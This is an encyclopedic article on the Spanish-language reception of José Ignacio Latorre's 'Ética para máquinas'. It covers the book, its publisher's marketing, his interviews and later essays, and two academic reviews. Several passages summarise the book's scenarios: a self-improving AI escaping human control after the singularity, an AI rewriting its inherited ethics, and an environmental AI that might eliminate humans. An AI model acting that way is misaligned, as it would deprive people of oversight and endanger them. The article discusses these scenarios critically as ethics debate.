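# The Spanish-Language Reception of José Ignacio Latorre's Ética para máquinas

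## What the book argues and how its publisher presented it

*Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for machines") is a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the Spanish quantum physicist José Ignacio Latorre. It drew a small, mostly descriptive response in Spanish, and few readers tested its arguments in print. Interviewers and event hosts let Latorre explain his views when the book came out, and later academic reviewers mainly summarised it.

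### The author and the book

In early 2019 Latorre was professor of theoretical physics at the University of Barcelona and director of a science centre at Benasque, in the Pyrenees. His doctorate was in elementary particle physics. The biography in *Kosmopolis 19* (2019), a festival page of the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB), adds postdoctoral work at MIT and the Niels Bohr Institute, and a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that was trying to build a quantum computer.

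Latorre knew AI as a tool, though he was not a philosopher and did not work in AI ethics. In *Neural Network Parametrization of Deep-Inelastic Structure Functions* (2002), Forte, Garrido, Latorre and colleagues used neural networks (programs that learn a pattern from examples by adjusting many internal connections) to describe data from experiments that probe the inside of protons. Latorre later founded NNPDF, a group that applies AI to data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. He had also written for general readers, most recently in *Cuántica* (2017), an introduction to quantum physics.

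Ariel, an imprint of the Planeta group, published *Ética para máquinas* on 5 February 2019. It runs to 320 pages, according to Editorial Ariel's *Ethics For Machines* (2019), the page on which the publisher offers the rights. An introduction comes first. Five parts follow, which Estebaranz Escribano (2021), in *Etica para máquinas*, a review with the same title as the book, goes through in turn:

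1. *Máquinas sin alma* (Machines without a soul), on tools, engines, weapons and calculators.
2. *Máquinas que parecen inteligentes* (Machines that seem intelligent), on how machines learn and begin to decide.
3. *Ética para máquinas* (Ethics for machines), on moral rules, law and work.
4. *Máquinas que nos superarán* (Machines that will surpass us), on AI that improves itself.
5. *Imitar el alma* (Imitating the soul), on whether an AI could feel or love.

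Latorre uses "soul" loosely, to mean that people can make friends with an intelligence, whatever it consists of. He says early on that he does not want a philosophical discussion of the soul's essence.

### From the bone to the singularity

Latorre builds his case on history, starting long before computers. In the opening chapter of *Ética para máquinas* (Latorre, 2019), which Ariel offers as a free sample, he retells the scene in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* in which an ape picks up a large bone and finds that it hits harder than a fist. Latorre calls a person with a tool a "humano aumentado", an augmented human. An axe can make someone a woodcutter, a firefighter or a killer, and glasses let a very short-sighted person get about alone.

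The energy in the ape's blow still comes from the ape, though. People then learned to take energy from water and wind, later from coal and petrol, and eventually from the atomic nucleus, so machines could do physical work that no living body could. Latorre sets this out in a table that starts with the hoe and ends with nuclear fusion.

Latorre gives most weight to the atomic bomb. He had made a documentary with Roy Glauber, a Manhattan Project physicist, and he reports Glauber's recollection that many scientists at Los Alamos wanted to demonstrate the bomb in Japan without killing anyone. They had no say in the decision. Latorre concludes that people make tools that go beyond their intended purpose, and then lose control of how others use them. He thinks the same could well happen with AI.

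Latorre says historians agree that the United States used the bomb to show its power to the Soviet Union and not to defeat Japan, but historians still dispute this. He also says the Soviet Tsar Bomba had a hundred million times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, when the real figure is a few thousand times. Neither error undermines his lesson, which is about who was responsible. He names the scientists who conceived the weapon, the people who gave the order and the pilot who chose the moment, and nobody could pass the blame to the bomb. He concludes, "La ética sigue en manos de los humanos, de momento" (ethics is still in human hands, for now).

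The book then turns to calculating machines, from the abacus to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Estebaranz Escribano's account, this part introduces the idea that people have lost abilities to machines. Their bodies weakened once engines did the heavy work, and their minds weakened too, so that adults who could once do integrals now take out a phone to divide a restaurant bill by two. Latorre is more even-handed about progress in the sample chapter, where he writes that augmented people suffer less pain and have more free time but live apart from nature and struggle to get on with one another.

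The third topic is decisions. Once a machine can learn, people can let it drive, assist a judge or choose a treatment. *Ética para máquinas* (Rexachs del Rosario, 2020), another review that shares the book's title, says that Latorre asks at this point which decisions people should hand over and which they should keep.

Latorre was still making the argument seven years later in *¿Ética para máquinas?* (Latorre, 2026), an essay that also calls for a new social contract between nature, humans and AI. He argues that people lost strength to strong machines and arithmetic to calculating machines, so machines that decide will bring a "declive ético", or ethical decline. He expects people to lose moral judgement when they leave decisions to AI, since to decide is to choose between good and evil. He adds that people will blame the AI when a decision turns out wrong, an excuse that was not available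 at Hiroshima.

The third step is the weakest. Two earlier losses are weak evidence that another will follow, and the losses may differ in kind. Latorre's own example is that muscles waste without use and recover at the gym, but the essay offers only this analogy for moral judgement. Someone would have to measure whether moral judgement wastes in the same way. Nor is every decision a choice between good and evil. A navigation app that picks a route takes over very little moral judgement from its user. The argument looks much stronger for courts and hospitals, where somebody has to answer for the outcome.

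The singularity is the point at which an AI able to improve itself escapes human understanding and control. Until then, people could, in principle, take their decisions back. Before the book came out, the CCCB's online magazine, CCCB Lab, published an excerpt in which Latorre gives a short history of the idea. He starts with a remark that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam attributed to his colleague John von Neumann, then moves on to Vinge, who in *Technological Singularity* (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

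Researchers use models under human control to look for better neural network designs. At some point, Latorre argues, a network will run that search itself and design a better network, which will in turn be better at designing the next. He compares it to a brilliant teenager who overtakes his schoolteachers, then his professors, then the best researchers of his time, and from then on has to teach himself. Unlike the teenager, the machine also benefits from a change of substrate (the physical material that does the thinking), because silicon can keep growing, whereas a brain is small, depends on a blood supply and dies.

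Latorre overstates this logic when he calls it overwhelming. A student who has surpassed every teacher still learns with the same brain and may well find each new result harder than the last. The loop keeps accelerating only if gains in ability outpace the growing difficulty of the next improvement. They might, but the excerpt contains no argument for this.

Latorre is less certain about what would emerge, and argues both for a single superior intelligence and for many. In favor of one, he says that a supreme intelligence would gain nothing from violence, and that two of them would merge, much as scientists join forces on a hard problem. He adds a simple model of an economy in which two players put money into a pot and a draw gives all of it to one of them. Over many rounds, players go broke one by one until a single player owns everything. These illustrations don't fit together very well,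 since the scientists cooperate and the players ruin each other. In favor of many, he points out that several approaches to a problem usually beat one, and that a species without genetic diversity cannot cope when conditions change. He also guesses that a lone superintelligence would become "supremely bored".

In Estebaranz Escribano's account of the fourth part, the singularity matters for ethics because people could no longer change how the machines behave or what they value. They could only hope that the original programmer had chosen well. The review gives the example of an AI tasked with protecting the environment. It might move the whole economy to clean and sustainable methods, or it might eliminate humans as the most destructive species, and either would fulfil the task. So humans have to supply the first ethics while they still can.

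By the same account, the AI would keep adjusting its ethics to suit its goals, just as human societies have gradually become less violent. But if a machine can rewrite the ethics it inherits, giving it good ones at the start guarantees less than the argument needs. Latorre seems to rely on the hope that greater intelligence brings better morals, which is also the basis for his idea of a peaceful superintelligence.

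### Kant and Bentham

If people are to give machines an ethics, they have to pick one. Latorre considers two old candidates.

The categorical imperative is Immanuel Kant's test of duty, which requires people to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep fails the test, because if everyone did that, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. Kant called the imperative categorical because it binds people whatever they want, so the false promise is wrong however much the borrower needs the money. The imperative differs from the advice to treat others as you would like them to treat you, which starts from one person's preferences.

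Utilitarianism, which philosophers associate with Jeremy Bentham, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. On this view, breaking a promise is right if it does more good than any alternative, after accounting for the damage to trust.

A programmer would have trouble with either. A flat rule against killing is short and predictable, but a machine that obeys it may have to stand by while several people die. A utilitarian machine can in theory rank any set of options, but it has to predict and quantify their consequences, and it may sacrifice one person to save five. Latorre illustrates the conflict between the two approaches with a security robot that is aiming at an armed bank robber.

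### What Ariel promised

Ariel, the publisher, wrote the copy on the cover, on the press sheet and in the catalogue to sell the book, so its description of the book as "extraordinario" (extraordinary) is advertising, not an independent judgement. On the cover, Ariel writes that the new machines "tomarán decisiones por nosotros, nos gobernarán" (will make decisions for us, will govern us), and that readers' responsibility now is to leave the machines a good legacy, "lo humano" (what is human).

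"Nos gobernarán" is an unconditional prediction. In Latorre's own account, that future depends on people continuing to delegate and on somebody building an AI that can improve itself. In the CCCB Lab excerpt he writes "if the Singularity is reached", and in the sample chapter, after forecasting that humanity will solve its energy problem, he asks readers not to take him too seriously. Still, Ariel's certainty has a basis in Latorre's own words. He called one part of the book "Machines that will surpass us", and the University of Barcelona's *Interview with J.I. Latorre in El Mundo*, a note on a newspaper interview for the launch, describes him as defending "an inevitable future" in which machines are better than people.

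"Lo humano" is harder to define. It sounds generous but gives a programmer nothing to work with. Latorre writes in the sample chapter that aggression, hatred and the need to kill are still in human genes. Those traits are human too, so someone would have to choose which ones to pass on, and the slogan doesn't address that choice.

Ariel gives a longer version in its press sheet, Editorial Ariel's *Ética para máquinas* (2019), adding that advanced AI calls into question people's essence and their place in life, and that people have already learned to live with machines that surpass them in strength and calculation. The English text on the rights page is slightly inaccurate, translating machines that "nos superarán" (will surpass us) as machines "that are passing us by".

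Other organisations reused Ariel's description. The University of Barcelona announced the book as popular science and then repeated the description almost word for word. Aspen Institute España's *Tech & Society* (2019), the page for a talk Latorre gave that February, includes the line about strength and calculation. Hay Festival's *Ethics for the Machines* is looser, presenting the book as guidance towards "an ethics for science", which is a different subject. None of these texts assesses the book, and the overlap between them does not show that several readers independently reached the same view.

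Ariel also listed "other titles" on the cover, including Joanne Baker's quantum physics primer *Cuántica*, two books by Pedro Baños on world domination, and David Graeber's *Trabajos de mierda* (*Bullshit Jobs*). The listed books are general non-fiction, and none is an academic work on AI ethics.

The most notable book Ariel lists alongside Latorre's is *Ética para Amador*, which the philosopher Fernando Savater addressed to his teenage son. Open Library's *Ética para Amador* (1991) also lists Ariel as the publisher. Editorial Ariel's *Ética para Amador* (2010), the sheet for a later edition, describes it as a great classic of popular philosophy and a "longseller". Editorial Ariel's *Pensar la vida* (2016), a volume for the book's 25th anniversary, counts it among Savater's best-selling works. Latorre's title follows the same pattern, with "máquinas" in place of "Amador". Ariel lists the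 two books together without comment, and the similarity between the titles doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

The word "para" ("for") is used differently in the titles of Savater's *Ética para Amador* and Latorre's *Ética para máquinas*. Savater wrote for a reader who could argue back, and he described his book as an invitation to reflect, not a "recetario de soluciones" (a recipe book of solutions). Latorre wrote for the people who will have to decide what goes into the machines, and they may need something closer to a set of solutions.

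## Interviews, press coverage and public events

Latorre spent much of 2019 presenting the book to a national newspaper, a think tank and a literary festival. The hosts' notices describe his thesis and career but include almost none of the questions people asked him. General searches for the title turn up no newspaper review, but one may exist, because such searches easily miss the archives of *La Vanguardia*, *ABC*, *Letras Libres*, the supplements *Babelia* and *El Cultural*, and Latin American newspapers.

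### The launch year

The national daily *El Mundo* interviewed Latorre when the book came out. The University of Barcelona's undated note on the interview carries the credit "Antonio Moreno/El Mundo"; Moreno could be the interviewer or the photographer. In the university's summary, Latorre defends a future in which machines will be better than people and also "more prepared to evolve". Only the second claim leads to the singularity, since a machine could beat people at every task its engineers train it for and still need engineers to build its successor. The note includes no questions, so it doesn't show whether the interviewer separated the two claims or doubted either of them.

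The think tank Aspen Institute España interviewed Latorre when he spoke on "Ethics for machines" in its Tech & Society programme. Its notice for the launch interview, *Interview to José Ignacio Latorre* (2019), is dated 12 March. It gives the subject as "his thesis on ethics and technology in the 21st century" and otherwise contains only a short CV. The institute's events diary lists almost the same text under 25 March, as a conference and debate, and adds Fundación Telefónica, the foundation of the Spanish telecoms company, as co-organiser. The two entries probably refer to one interview that staff posted twice. Neither names the interviewer or includes a question.

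In November 2019 Latorre discussed *Ética para máquinas* on stage with the journalist Carolina Robino at Hay Festival in Arequipa, Peru. The programme that Hay Festival (2019) announced for 7–10 November had about a hundred events and listed him under scientific discovery, alongside the AI expert Omar Flórez and the palliative care physician Kathryn Mannix. His appearance is the clearest sign that the book had an audience outside Spain within a year of publication. It is also the only 2019 event for which it should be easy to check whether Latorre was challenged, because Hay Festival offers subscribers a recording. The public description covers only his career and the book's aim.

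Some of his appearances that year had little to do with the book. On 21 March he joined the science writer Philip Ball at Kosmopolis, the Barcelona literature festival. CCCB's *Philip Ball and José Ignacio Latorre* (2019) describes a conversation about quantum computing, covering who will build the first universal quantum computer and whether the economy can survive a machine that decrypts all communications. Latorre was a well-known quantum physicist before he wrote about ethics, and Hay Festival also introduced him as a physicist. Hosts may therefore have invited him for his physics, the book or both.

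None of the 2019 notices records an objection to the claim that machines will inevitably surpass people, or a reply from Latorre. This is only weak evidence that nobody objected, because organisers have little reason to put an awkward question in an announcement. Any objections there were don't seem to have changed his view much. In his 2026 essay for *Telos*, Fundación Telefónica's magazine, he writes that a human born today will be less intelligent than the surrounding machines, and adds, "Es inexorable" (it is inexorable).

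An interviewer could have asked Latorre about a tension in his writing. In *El abismo ético* (Latorre, 2025), an essay for *Cuarenta Naipes*, a journal at an Argentine university, he says that humans are advancing inexorably towards a society dominated by advanced technology. Near the end, he says that they will have to decide together who develops that technology, who supervises it and who benefits. These claims can both be true if the arrival of superior machines is inevitable but people can still make those decisions. Yet a society that really decides who may develop a technology also has some control over how fast it arrives, and perhaps over whether it arrives at all.

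### From ethical decline to a new contract

*El abismo ético* also contains an early version of what Latorre now calls ethical decline. He writes that people will delegate decisions to machines on a vast scale and will weaken ethically as a result. The journal published the essay in June 2025, but he may have written it years earlier, because it presents 53-qubit quantum computers as the current state of the art and Google announced one in 2019.

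By May 2026 Latorre was calling the idea "declive ético" (ethical decline) and had added a second cause besides lack of practice. He writes in *Telos* that society may surrender its moral principles to biased interests, written into programs that most people do not understand. Someone could keep an excellent moral sense and still live under rules that a company had built into its software. Practice would help only with the first cause. Addressing the second requires people outside the company to be able to inspect the program or build their own. The hopeful scenario at the end of the essay fits this second cause well. In it, open science makes general AI understandable, every university can produce advanced models, and lawmakers keep correcting their mistakes. Latorre calls himself "tan naíf como valiente" (as naive as he is brave) for working towards it.

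Fundación Telefónica announced that the essay opened a new section of *Telos* called "Ética_mente". The foundation already knew Latorre, having co-organised the Aspen event seven years earlier. Latorre answers the question in his title, whether machines should have ethics, with "Un tajante sí" (an emphatic yes). He calls ethical principles in AI the safest option, and perhaps the only one, for preserving life together in a democracy.

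Most of the essay, however, is about the society around the machines. Latorre returns to the social contract, the idea of philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau that people give up some freedoms in exchange for the protection of the group. Those philosophers used the contract to explain how people moved from a state of nature to a society. Latorre thinks people are now making an equally large move, from a society governed by humans to one controlled by non-human intelligence, and that they need a new contract for it. The parties would be nature, humans and AI. Nature would become part of the sovereign, with a will that governments must respect. AI would have duties and rights, and would help to write the contract.

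Latorre's most specific proposals are about money. He says machines will eliminate jobs that once looked safe from technology, so he wants machines to pay taxes, and he sees no alternative to a universal basic income. He adds that work may become a privilege. He also wants the contract to settle what the young owe the old, because he is sure that science will extend human life and that younger generations will come to see these obligations as a burden.

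The three-party contract is hard to reconcile with Latorre's own account of a social contract, in which each party gives something up and gets protection in return. Citizens can do that, but it is unclear what freedom an AI would give up or what it would need protection from, and Latorre doesn't explain either in the essay. Nature can't state its will, so some human would have to speak for it. Letting AI help write the rules is also circular. In the 2019 book, humans had to supply the first ethics while they still could. An AI would already need good ethics to be a suitable co-author of the contract, and giving it those ethics is most of the hard work.

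### The sealed verdict

Latorre's example from public administration is more useful than the grand scheme, because someone could try it. A city wants a new building, so officials publish the requirements, any firm may bid, and a human panel chooses the winner. The panel also has an AI, which engineers have trained under strict supervision and with as little bias as possible. The AI produces a reasoned verdict, which the panel sees only after discussing the bids and choosing a firm.

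If the panel and the AI both chose firm A, the city awards the contract unanimously. If the AI chose firm B, the panel has to explain why it disagrees, and the dispute goes to a higher body. If the AI was wrong, engineers review its training. Otherwise its choice stands and firm B gets the contract. Latorre expects this system to gradually eliminate corruption in public contracting.

The order of the steps is the best part of the design. People who see a machine's answer first tend to rely on it. Here the panel must weigh the bids and decide before it sees the AI's sealed verdict, so its members keep practising judgement. In Latorre's analogy with weakened muscles, this procedure gives officials exercise. He offers it as a cure for corruption, but it is also his most practical answer to ethical decline.

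The proposal would not prevent all corruption. A dishonest official can write the requirements so that only one firm meets them, and an AI that judges bids against those requirements may then pick the same firm, in which case no review is triggered. A panel also has to defend its choice only when it disagrees with the AI, so busy officials would soon learn to guess what the AI will choose and would end up relying on it again.

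The higher body can easily tell when an AI has misread a price. It would have more difficulty if the panel preferred a greener building at a higher cost and the AI preferred the cheaper one, because neither would have made a mistake that retraining could fix. The higher body would have to decide what the city values, which is the sort of question raised in 2019 by the example of the robot and the bank robber.

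The example still adds to the 2019 argument. The book's question of which decisions to hand over seemed to imply that each must go entirely to humans or to machines. The sealed verdict divides a single decision between them and puts some of the ethics into a procedure that people can watch, so less depends on what a programmer put inside the machine. It is odd, though, that an author so worried about people giving up their judgement lets the AI win whenever the humans fail to prove it wrong.

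### Constanza and the lonely

Latorre developed the contract into a book, *Un nuevo contrato social* (Rosamerón, 2026), and the magazine *Ethic* interviewed him about it on 4 September. The headline, *El gran peligro de la IA es un declive ético* (Palomo, 2026), comes from Latorre's warning that ethical decline is AI's great danger. Ariel's 2019 cover copy for *Ética para máquinas* had said that machines would make decisions for people, and Palomo's introduction reports Latorre's view that they have started to do so.

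Palomo begins by asking why Latorre treated a dry subject as a conversation with a machine, and then asks about his own relationship with AI. Both are open questions, and neither addresses whether machine superiority or ethical decline is inevitable. In answer to the second, Latorre says that the Center for Quantum Technologies in Singapore, which he directs, had that week released its first paper written entirely by AI. He says the AI resolved a conjecture and wrote the whole paper, including the abstract and references, and that the paper went online under the name of the person who had guided it. In *Telos* four months earlier, he had described new science by AI as something still to come.

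The signature is relevant to Latorre's argument that people will blame the AI for wrong decisions. Here a person signed work that the AI had done, so someone is answerable for mistakes. But one researcher may not be able to honestly vouch for a proof they only guided, especially as the proofs get harder.

Latorre replied to the first question that he had invented an AI agent called Constanza because a review of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century political thought seemed impossible to offer readers today. He said the response had been enormous and added, "Muchísimas personas solitarias hablan con sus dispositivos" (a great many lonely people talk to their devices).

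On page 25 of *Ética para máquinas*, in the sample chapter, Latorre calls it "more than likely" that sophisticated algorithms will enter people's private lives and become the most faithful companions of the lonely and the old. He expects people to insult them, plead with them, confide in them and "divorce" the ones they don't like. He argues that this should work because a gentle voice comforts people even when they know that it is artificial and that everything it says is false. Latorre returns to the idea in *El abismo ético*, where he describes an elderly widow whom hardly anyone visits or calls. He writes that an affectionate artificial voice will soon telephone her and learn how she likes to be treated, aided by training on a hundred thousand similar cases.

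The central forecast has held up. It was not very risky, since people had confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, but in 2019 few popular books on AI would have put it on the third page of the first chapter. His remarks to Palomo only weakly support the details, because he gave no figures and mentioned lonely people without singling out the old. People can also talk to a device without it being their most faithful companion.

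Latorre's tone has also changed. In 2019 he used the confidants to unsettle readers about what a soul is. In 2026 he says that they raise very interesting questions about the future of intimacy. He could have gone further, because lonely people are a good test of ethical decline. The widow who tells the voice her troubles may well go on to ask it whether she should forgive her son, a moral decision that no sealed envelope makes her think through first.

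### Who agreed with him

An invitation shows that a host expected Latorre to interest an audience, and the host's summary shows which of his claims the host chose to repeat. In 2019 hosts mostly repeated his claim that machines would surpass people, and by 2026 they were also repeating his claims about ethical decline and the contract. A host can repeat a claim without believing it, so evidence of agreement has to come from people stating their own views.

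In *La refundación de la política es con la Tierra*, published in the Chilean paper *El Clarín* on 3 October 2026, the columnist Antonio Elizalde (2026) argues that the social contract of the Enlightenment is exhausted. He cites Pope Leo XIV, the International Rights of Nature Tribunal and Latorre, three voices that he says people will probably never hear together. He calls Latorre's thesis that AIs must enter the new social contract "incómoda pero inevitable" (uncomfortable but inevitable), so he supports Latorre's argument of 2026 and not the singularity. He also praises Latorre for denouncing technological naivety, although Latorre had cheerfully called himself naive a few months earlier.

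In Elizalde's version, AIs belong in the contract because they already take part in decisions that affect human lives, whether or not they think or feel as people do. This is a clearer reason than Latorre gives in *Telos*, where he mainly insists that there is no going back. But it may also bring in programs that don't need to be in the contract, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, which takes part in such decisions but which the bank can already answer for.

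## Academic reviews of the book

Two academics reviewed *Ética para máquinas*, one for an Argentine journal in 2020 and the other for a Madrid journal in 2021. The reviews total four pages, and both mainly summarise the book, with little or no assessment of its arguments. Searches by title and by journal found no third academic review, no critical review by a philosopher, and no reply from Latorre to either reviewer.

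### Deciding what to delegate

Rexachs del Rosario, a computer scientist at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, wrote a review of about 300 words, almost all of it summary, for a journal of educational technology at the National University of La Plata. In her account, the book starts with the tasks that people have already delegated and moves on to the future, where Latorre argues that developing ethical AI "depende de nosotros" (depends on us).

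Rexachs del Rosario assesses the book in a single sentence, calling Latorre's view of AI "amplia y no catastrofista" (broad and not catastrophist). "Broad" fits a book that starts with an ape's bone and ends by asking whether an AI could love. Judging by the free sample chapter, "not catastrophist" describes Latorre's tone better than his forecasts. In that chapter, he refuses to condemn industrial progress as a whole because "todo extremo es incorrecto" (every extreme is wrong), but he also thinks that current advances in AI will probably take terrible turns, and he names the "dehumanisation" of human beings as the next step after the information age. Rexachs del Rosario also leaves out the singularity, the most alarming idea in the book, though she had only one page.

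She repeats some of the book's questions without trying to answer them. One is which decisions people will program into the source code of very powerful, highly connected machines. A computer scientist might have objected to the wording, because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples and no line of its code contains the decision. In a traditional program, someone can write a rule into the code and read it back. Latorre himself asks on page 106, in a passage that Estebaranz Escribano quotes, whether people understand what an artificial neuron is doing.

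If they don't, giving a machine an ethics means training it and then testing whether it has learned the right thing, which is much harder than choosing a good rule. Engineers can still add a rule by hand, such as a lock that stops a robot from firing at a person, but the robot still has to recognise a person, and it learns to do that in the same opaque way.

### Machines that take control

Estebaranz Escribano reviewed the book for *Mediaciones Sociales*, a social science journal at her own university, the Complutense in Madrid. She praises Latorre's writing, saying that he explains each historical advance "de forma amena y con ejemplos sencillos" (in a lively way and with simple examples), and effectively recommends the book by calling it an essay for all audiences. She calls the part on the singularity a "reflexión crítica" (critical reflection) but does not say what Latorre criticises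 in it.

Her summary gives much more detail on how machines came to learn. Engineers first built expert systems, which combined a specialist's knowledge with a computer's speed. These did well at chess but failed at problems that are hard to model, such as understanding human language. Researchers then tried to imitate how people learn. McCulloch and Pitts devised an artificial neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt later proposed the perceptron, a variant that could solve only linear problems (those where a straight line can separate two kinds of case). Networks with several layers of neurons overcame that limit. She then moves on to humanoid robots that frighten people by looking almost human, to cyborgs, and to a struggle between humans and machines over jobs, which will replace the struggle between left and right.

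Rexachs del Rosario leaves readers to choose what to delegate, whereas Estebaranz Escribano tells them that they will lose that choice, in language very close to the publisher's. On the cover, Ariel says that machines will surpass people, make decisions for them and govern them. Estebaranz Escribano writes that they will surpass people "en todos los sentidos" (in every sense), "tomarán el control" (will take control) and govern them. Taking control is a stronger claim than making decisions, since people can let a machine make decisions for them and still be able to switch it off.

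She may have taken the emphasis from the cover or from the book itself. CCCB Lab likewise says, in its introduction to an advance excerpt from Latorre, that self-improving technology will overcome its dependence on humans. In either case, her wording is poor evidence that an independent reader assessed the forecast and found it convincing.

The two readings can both be accurate, because Rexachs del Rosario describes the period in which people still decide what to hand over to machines, and Estebaranz Escribano describes what comes after it. Neither reviewer asks how long the first period lasts, which a reader would need to know.

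Estebaranz Escribano does raise a good question of her own near the start. After saying that machines will govern people, she asks whether people could prevent this by giving machines a human ethics. Ariel's copy presents machine rule as settled and ethics as a legacy to the new rulers. She goes further by suggesting that ethics might keep humans in charge. She never returns to the question, and her account of the singularity implies that the answer is no.

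But the ethics could include a duty to accept human correction. Camelo's *Un Tesoro nuevo y antiguo*, an article about a Vatican document on AI, has one paragraph on Latorre. It attributes to him the similar view that AI must obey human ethical norms and not create its own. This is hard to reconcile with Estebaranz Escribano's summary, in which AI gradually changes its ethics to suit its goals. Latorre could want the first and expect the second, but then he would need to explain how people could achieve the first. Camelo cites no page and dates the book to 2020, so his paragraph isn't enough to establish what Latorre wrote.

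Estebaranz Escribano also reports, without comment, the book's claim that the AI regulating society will not take bribes from large corporations and will make society fairer. A reviewer could have objected in 2021 that a corporation that trains the AI can build its own interests into it without bribery. By 2026 Latorre himself was giving a similar warning about biased interests inside the programs.

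In explaining why machines should take over some decisions, she writes that humans are "demasiado imparciales" (too impartial) to make them, when she must mean "parciales" (biased). With that correction, the sentence is a serious argument for letting an AI assist a judge. The usual reply is that a machine that learns from past human decisions may also learn their bias. Camelo reports a similar warning from the Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras in the paragraph before the one on Latorre.

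Estebaranz Escribano makes other slips. She credits the difference engine, a mechanical calculator, to Ada Lovelace, but Charles Babbage designed it. Lovelace is known for her notes on his later Analytical Engine. Estebaranz Escribano also puts Rosenblatt's work more than two decades after 1943, although the gap was about fifteen years. She lists "bombas de nitrógeno" (nitrogen bombs) among the killing machines. That mistake is hers, because Latorre describes a hydrogen bomb in the sample chapter. The other two could come from the book, since the sample stops before it reaches calculating machines.

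These errors matter more because hers is the only detailed published account of the later parts, and they are a reason to be careful with its finer points. She also mixes her own comparisons into the summary. Her list of references has three entries: a book on defeating death, an article on Nietzsche from a philosophy website, and one on Kant from *Psicología y Mente*, a popular psychology website. She uses the Nietzsche article to compare the long-lived cyborg with his superman, who answers to nobody and lives by his own values. The comparison is loose because someone could live for three hundred years and keep everyone else's values, but her use of the Kant article does more harm.

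### The robot and the bank robber

The only ethical case that either reviewer works through is on pages 193 and 194 of the book. In Estebaranz Escribano's account, a man with a gun enters a bank to rob it, moving about wildly and shouting. Several police officers confront him, and he shoots one dead. A security robot that controls a rifle has him in its sights, and Latorre asks what the robot should do.

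The first answer comes from Kant's categorical imperative. By her account, the imperative forbids killing, Latorre finds this irrefutable, and so the robot does not shoot. Her reason is that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. In a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant rejected that maxim as a substitute for his own test. He pointed out that a criminal could use it against the judge who sentences him, since the judge would not want to go to prison either, and the robber could use it against the robot in the same way.

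The definition she quotes from *Psicología y Mente* describes the imperative as something people do because they consider it necessary, with no further motive, and as applying in every situation. It leaves out the test, so a programmer with only this definition could not work out which rules pass.

Kant's actual test may well allow the shot. Everyone could follow the rule "I will kill an attacker when nothing else will stop him from killing someone" without defeating its purpose, unlike the rule of making false promises. Kant also supported the death penalty for murder, so he did not derive a flat ban on killing from his principle. The answer Estebaranz Escribano presents as Kantian comes from a simple rule against killing, not from Kant's test.

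Her second answer is utilitarian. She says that Bentham's philosophy quickly solves the case, because only the robber dies if the robot shoots, and more people die if it doesn't. But a few lines earlier she had written only that more people "puede morir" (may die), so her quick solution depends on treating those deaths as certain.

The robot has to estimate what the robber will do next. Suppose that a shot would certainly kill him, that he would otherwise survive, and that every life counts equally. Shooting then saves lives on average only if the number of people he is expected to kill is greater than one plus the number of bystanders the shot is expected to kill. If the robot estimates a 30 percent chance that he will kill one more person, the expected number is 0.3, and it should hold its fire. If it estimates a 60 percent chance that he will kill two people, the expected number is 1.2,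 and it should shoot. But if the shot also had a 25 percent chance of killing a bystander, it would be expected to kill 1.25 people, and the robot should hold its fire.

These numbers are invented, but a real robot would need similar ones, and it would have to estimate them in seconds from the behaviour of a shouting man. The officer's death matters here only as evidence that the robber is willing to kill, since no choice can bring the officer back. This sum is still too simple for Bentham, who counted well-being and not just lives. He would also want to know whether the police could talk the man into surrendering, and how people would feel about having armed robots in banks.

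Estebaranz Escribano's review cites page 194 for Bentham's principle but gives no page for the claim that the principle solves the case quickly. That claim may be Latorre's or her own interpretation. The book's free sample ends at page 49, so it doesn't include the cited page.

She also writes that the robot cannot resolve the dilemma because humans can't resolve it either. But police officers have rules for this situation. The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force in defence of another person when absolutely necessary. A programmer who started from that rule would be much closer to a solution than one who had to choose between Kant and Bentham, although courts still argue over what was necessary in a given case, and a robot would still have to estimate the danger.

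The robber is also a poor example of how the two philosophers differ, because both might permit shooting him if he were about to kill again. The example would work better if he were hiding behind a hostage, because a utilitarian robot might kill the hostage to save five other people, while a Kantian one would refuse.

Camelo says that Latorre defends a "moderate utilitarianism", which weighs consequences but recognises limits to delegating moral decisions to machines. Estebaranz Escribano reports no such preference. In her account, Latorre says that programmers should consider Kant's imperative, and Bentham appears as a possible alternative when it fails. In the bank example, Camelo's version would allow a third option, in which the robot estimates the danger and a human officer decides whether to fire. This would keep a person responsible, provided the officer has time to think before deciding.

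### Who pays for the parked car

Both reviewers say the book asks who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Rexachs del Rosario asks what responsibilities follow when an algorithm is badly programmed or insufficiently developed. Estebaranz Escribano gives the example of an AI-controlled car that crashes into a parked one. The driver, the AI's manufacturer, or the car itself, as if it were a person, might have to pay. She says many people oppose holding the machine responsible because the company behind it would then face no penalty, even if its machines failed and killed someone. She doesn't say who these people are or whether Latorre is one of them.

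Their argument is good but limited. A car has no money, so the owner of the parked car would get nothing, and the manufacturer would have less reason to fix the fault. But Estebaranz Escribano describes the option as treating the car like a "persona física", the legal term for a human being, and the law also recognises companies as persons.

In Letras Libres (2023), the philosopher Antonio Diéguez separates moral responsibility from causal and legal responsibility. He argues that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do, because they have no free will or consciousness. The law could still, in principle, hold them liable, as it does corporations. In the example of a car that causes damage, perhaps nobody is morally to blame, because the manufacturer tested it carefully, but someone still has to pay for the repair.

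Legal personhood works for companies partly because they have assets that a court can seize. A car would need a fund or an insurance policy. If the manufacturer had to pay the premiums, and these rose after every crash, it would still be penalised. So the objection that Estebaranz Escribano reports applies to a car without a fund or insurance, but is weaker if the manufacturer has to insure the car.

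Rexachs del Rosario's question assumes bad programming or unfinished work, so it leaves out mistakes a network can make that no careful engineer would have foreseen. If the law required proof of fault, the owner of the parked car might get no compensation for such a mistake. Making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault would avoid this, though it might also discourage companies from selling cars that are safer than human drivers but still crash occasionally.

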